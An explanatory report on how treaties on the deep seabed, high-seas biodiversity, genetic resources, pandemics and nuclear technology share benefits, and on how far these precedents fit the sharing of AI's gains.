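Governments at the UN tax talks mostly argue about which countries helped to earn a profit. In some other treaties, they have promised to share benefits based on broader principles, such as that a resource belongs to everyone or that each country controls its own plants and viruses. These principles may have shaped the terms, or negotiators may have added them to bargains they would have struck anyway. Evidence on this includes what happened to the terms when powerful states objected and what other countries actually received.

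| Treaty | Stated ground | Duty to share | Received by late 2026 | Main resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 (deep seabed) | Common heritage of mankind | Equitable sharing of mining income | No mining income | Industrial states |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement, 2023 | Common heritage alongside freedom of the high seas | Samples, data and yearly payments by developed members | No payments yet due | States with biotechnology industries |
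| Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | The provider state's sovereignty | Whatever user and provider agree | Payments under separate contracts, often small | Industries that use genetic material |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Exchange for restraint, and a right to peaceful nuclear energy | "Fullest possible exchange" of technology | Some aid; reactors mostly at a price | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined |
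| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Equity, and sovereignty over pathogens | A fifth of pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests | Nothing, as it is not yet open for signature | Richer states and drug companies, over conditions on data |

### Common heritage on the deep seabed

The ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction holds lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, part of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, makes this seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any of it. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. The Authority must provide for equitable sharing of the income from mining, with particular attention to developing states.

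Under common ownership, a landlocked country that never sends out a ship has a claim because its people are among the owners, regardless of their need or contribution. Thomas Paine similarly thought that everyone owned the earth.

The 1982 Convention backed the principle with strong terms. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and member states would pay for its first mine. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology if it could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. The United States voted against the Convention, and most other industrial states had still not ratified it a decade later. According to the United Nations, the difficulties with the mining rules came "primarily" from industrialized countries.

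Governments renegotiated the seabed mining terms in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which reaffirms the common heritage principle but cancels many of the provisions that gave it force.

| Subject | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it can't buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise and developing states seek it on the open market or through joint ventures |
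| Funding | States pay for one Enterprise mine | No duty to pay for any |
| Production | Limits that protect countries mining the same metals on land | No limits, only "sound commercial principles" |
| Payments by miners | The Convention sets fees and profit shares | Rates stay within the range that miners on land pay |
| Revision | A special conference reviews the system | The Authority's members may review it if its Council recommends this |

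The voting rules changed too. The Council has 36 members, and three of its voting groups have only four states each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. A decision of substance fails if a majority of any group opposes it, so three of the four investors can block a decision that the other 33 members want. Developing states also have a group that can block decisions, but stopping a mine is hard for anyone. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council normally has 60 days to reject it, which requires two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in every group.

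The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with Russia, Colombia, Peru and four others abstaining (United Nations, *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). Developing countries probably accepted weaker terms because, without the states that had the money and machines, the system would have had little income to share. Australia's delegate welcomed the agreement because it would make universal participation possible (United Nations, *General Assembly Official Records*, 1994).

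Bargaining changed the terms a great deal, but some of what the principle required survived. The Authority must still share income equitably and use some of it to help developing countries whose own mines lose business to seabed mining. Industrial states accepted a duty to share future income but refused to supply a competitor with technology.

#### What the Authority has shared

No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the International Seabed Authority has had no mining income to share. According to the Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*, its finance committee has worked on a sharing rule since 2018. The committee has considered three formulas based on accepted measures of inequality and social welfare, and a Common Heritage Fund that would pay for training and ocean research. Members have asked it to keep working on both the formulas and the fund. Governments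 rarely describe money they might owe one another in terms of justice, but the committee considers the sharing rules "inspired by distributive justice".

Article 82 of the Convention does set an exact formula for a different resource, the part of a country's own continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. A state that extracts oil or minerals there pays nothing for five years, then 1 percent of the value of production, rising by a point a year to 7 percent. If a field produced $1 billion worth of oil a year, the state would owe $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth. Coastal states accepted these payments in a compromise that recognized their rights over the wider shelf.

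The Authority would pass these continental shelf payments on only to states that have ratified the Convention. Its finance committee notes that deep-seabed income has no such restriction. A family in a country that never joined would therefore have a claim to deep-seabed income, as part of mankind, but not to the shelf payments.

#### The state that stayed out

The United States did not join the treaty after the 1994 changes, and it treats seabed mining as a freedom open to any state. In January 2026 its ocean agency, NOAA, adopted a rule for issuing mining permits under American law, without going through the Authority. The next day, a subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometers of the Pacific. NOAA has found the application complete enough to proceed, and the company expects a decision by early 2027 (The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since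 Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026)).

The Authority's members insisted in July that only the Authority may regulate this mining (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). They disagree about whether anyone should mine at all, and 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause.

Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law requires the United States to prevent pollution, even though it never joined the Convention. He separates this duty from what he calls the "allocative bargain" over the minerals. If he is right that sharing them is a bargain, a state that never agreed to it has a better excuse for refusing to share than for polluting. But if mankind owns the minerals, a state must share them whether or not it signs.

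The principle still gives other states practical leverage, because the Convention forbids them to recognize rights to minerals mined outside the Authority's rules. If refiners in member states refused to buy the metal, mining without the Authority would be worth less and an agreement with it would be worth more.

### Genes from the high seas

Organisms from the open ocean can yield useful enzymes and medicines. When states negotiated over these organisms, developing countries wanted to apply the common heritage principle, while states with strong biotechnology industries preferred the freedom of the high seas, which lets anyone collect and use what they find. The resulting agreement lists both among its principles.

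Its terms also fall between the two. Anyone may collect samples, but parties must make samples and data available to others. Developed parties must also pay a yearly sum equal to half their contribution to the agreement's budget. A country that contributes $400,000 to the budget would pay another $200,000, regardless of how much its companies had earned from marine genes. The parties may later adopt other payments, such as a percentage of sales.

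Flat contributions are crude, but they avoid the need to value each gene sequence separately. A company may compare thousands of sequences to develop one drug, and nobody can say how much each contributed. AI developers' use of public text raises the same problem on a larger scale.

The BBNJ agreement took effect in January 2026, and its members first meet in January 2027. Contributions depend on the budget they adopt there, so no developed country owes one yet. Rules on sharing money need a three-quarters majority if consensus fails, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). The article lists 104 parties in October, 22 of them African. If all 104 voted, a rule would need 78 votes. The African members could block it with five allies, and 27 richer members could also block it.

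### Where the provider state owns the resource

The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, is based on each country's sovereignty over the plants, animals and microbes within its borders. A company that wants to study a plant generally needs the consent of the country that provides it, and the two sides share the benefits on "mutually agreed terms". Indigenous and local communities have a say where they hold rights to the resource or to knowledge about it.

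The Protocol therefore sets who may refuse and leaves the price to bargaining. The right to refuse matters a lot because a company that could take a plant for free would get its whole value and leave the country with nothing. A company that needs the country's consent gets nothing without a deal, so there is a surplus to divide. Property law gives a farmer the same bargaining position by barring neighbors from taking the harvest.

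Payments have varied. In South Africa, tea processors agreed in 2019 to pay 1.5 percent of the farm price of rooibos to the San and Khoi, who knew about the plant before the industry existed. The first payment was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000. Under an earlier contract with a Dutch company over teff, a cereal, Ethiopia received only about €4,000 and a short research project before the company went bankrupt.

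When benefit-sharing is based on countries' sovereignty over their genetic resources, a country's share depends on whether it has something useful, not on how poor it is. A poor country with few unusual species would get little, and if five countries had the same plant, a company could buy from whichever charged least. The United States, home to many of the companies that use genetic material, has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity.

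Companies can also download a plant's genetic sequence instead of asking for the plant. In 2024 the members of the parent convention agreed that large firms using such data should pay 1 percent of profits or 0.1 percent of revenue into a fund. A firm with $2 billion in profit and $10 billion in revenue would pay $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. The payments are voluntary unless a country chooses to require them.

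### Vaccines in exchange for viruses

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 framework for influenza, under which countries provide samples and manufacturers promise some vaccines and contribute about $28 million a year. The framework was clearly bargained, but Indonesia had complained that the old arrangement was unfair.

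COVID-19 prompted the same complaint about other diseases. The WHO (2025) Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, names equity as "a goal, principle and outcome" and also recognizes each state's sovereign right over its biological resources. Under Article 12, countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences and, "on an equal footing", share the benefits.

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO a target of 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests as it made them. It would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

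Need therefore determines who gets the doses, but their number was negotiated. If a disease mainly killed children in poor countries, a rule based entirely on need might direct 60 or 80 percent of production there. According to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), developing countries pushed hard for a fixed percentage and got one. The last dispute was over technology transfer. Some governments wanted it to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text refers to transfer "as mutually agreed". Rich states had also defended their control of technology in the seabed negotiations.

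#### Why the annex is unfinished

The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on how the exchange would work, and they missed their original deadline of May 2026. The main dispute, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026), is over access to data on new pathogens. Richer countries want scientists to have fast, open access, while many lower-income countries want users to register and sign contracts first, because a promise of vaccines is hard to enforce once a company has the data.

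James Love, director of the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes attaching the conditions to products instead. Scientists could use the data freely, but a company would have to accept sharing terms before it could sell the resulting vaccine in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another nonprofit, objects that poorer countries would lose their leverage, because a company could refuse the terms years later. Whether she is right depends on how many large markets join, because a company can ignore a small country's conditions more easily than the European Union's.

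The United States has left WHO and is making separate deals that exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, fears these deals will undermine the common system. A country that has already traded its data has less to withhold in the talks.

At the eighth round of talks, in September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the annex should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A ninth round ended on November 13, and members reported progress and still aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) mentions three more rounds between January and March.

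### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 looks most like a trade. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. All parties agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament.

Yet Article IV also calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right". If states had this right before they signed, access to the technology can't simply be something given in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Iran has cited the right to defend its uranium enrichment, while the United States denies that the right covers enrichment.

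The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't specify how much nuclear technology countries must share, and countries have mostly had to buy their reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency also helps countries with medicine, farming and power, and in the early 2020s it sought voluntary contributions of roughly €90 million a year for this work. Some of the help goes to Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, so it isn't purely a reward for signing.

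Article V had a bolder pricing rule. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions, and nuclear powers were to supply these at a charge that excluded research and development. No country ever received one. The same rule would be very generous for AI, because a developer that spent $10 billion creating a model and $1 a month serving each user could charge other countries only about $1 a month per user.

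India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules. In 2008 they exempted India, which was by then an attractive market and a strategic partner for the United States. The exemption gave India, which had built nuclear weapons, much of the same access to nuclear trade as countries that had given them up. Bargaining explains this better than the treaty's principles do.

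### What the principles changed

A principle has clearly changed a treaty if a state accepts a term that self-interest would have led it to refuse. Few of these benefit-sharing terms pass that test. Landlocked states' equal claim on the seabed comes close, since they had no mining fleets or coasts to bargain with. They did, however, have dozens of votes at the conference that wrote the Convention.

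The principles have influenced how benefits are divided more than how large they are. Seabed miners will pay about what miners on land pay, and the Authority must then divide the money equitably. Drug companies would offer a negotiated share, and WHO would allocate it by need. A skeptic could say that rich states allow this because they don't much mind which poor country benefits, but the allocation still matters to the people who get the doses.

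Principles also affect bargaining by establishing who may refuse a deal. Indonesia could withhold its virus samples without taking anything from anyone, and sovereignty gave it a reason that other governments could accept. Such principles change the range of possible agreements, though the parties still have to bargain.

### How far the precedents fit AI

The principle of common heritage fits AI's raw materials, and perhaps the public knowledge behind it, better than it fits the models. Nobody made the minerals on the seabed, whereas people built the models, and private companies own most of the best ones. The General Assembly also declared the seabed a common heritage in 1970, before miners had large profits to defend, while AI companies already earn billions. States might still find it easier to agree on sharing gains that nobody has made yet, which are the kind the Windfall Clause is meant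 to cover.

*The Principle of Shared Utilization of Benefits* proposes applying the sharing principle from genetics to AI, citing a 2005 UNESCO declaration on bioethics. The comparison is reasonable because countries supply AI developers with data and minerals, but governments have different leverage in the two cases. A government can withhold a plant that no company has collected, but not text that developers have already copied. It can still refuse new data, data center sites or access to its market. Love's proposal for vaccines would also use market access, by making developers accept sharing terms before they sell.

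The Pandemic Agreement would also reach private companies, through binding contracts between manufacturers and WHO. An AI body could sign similar contracts with developers for a fraction of their computing time and allocate it by need. But unlike a vaccine dose that has already been given, access to a hosted model can end overnight if the developer or its government shuts it off. In this respect AI access is more like reactor fuel, which a customer has to keep buying.
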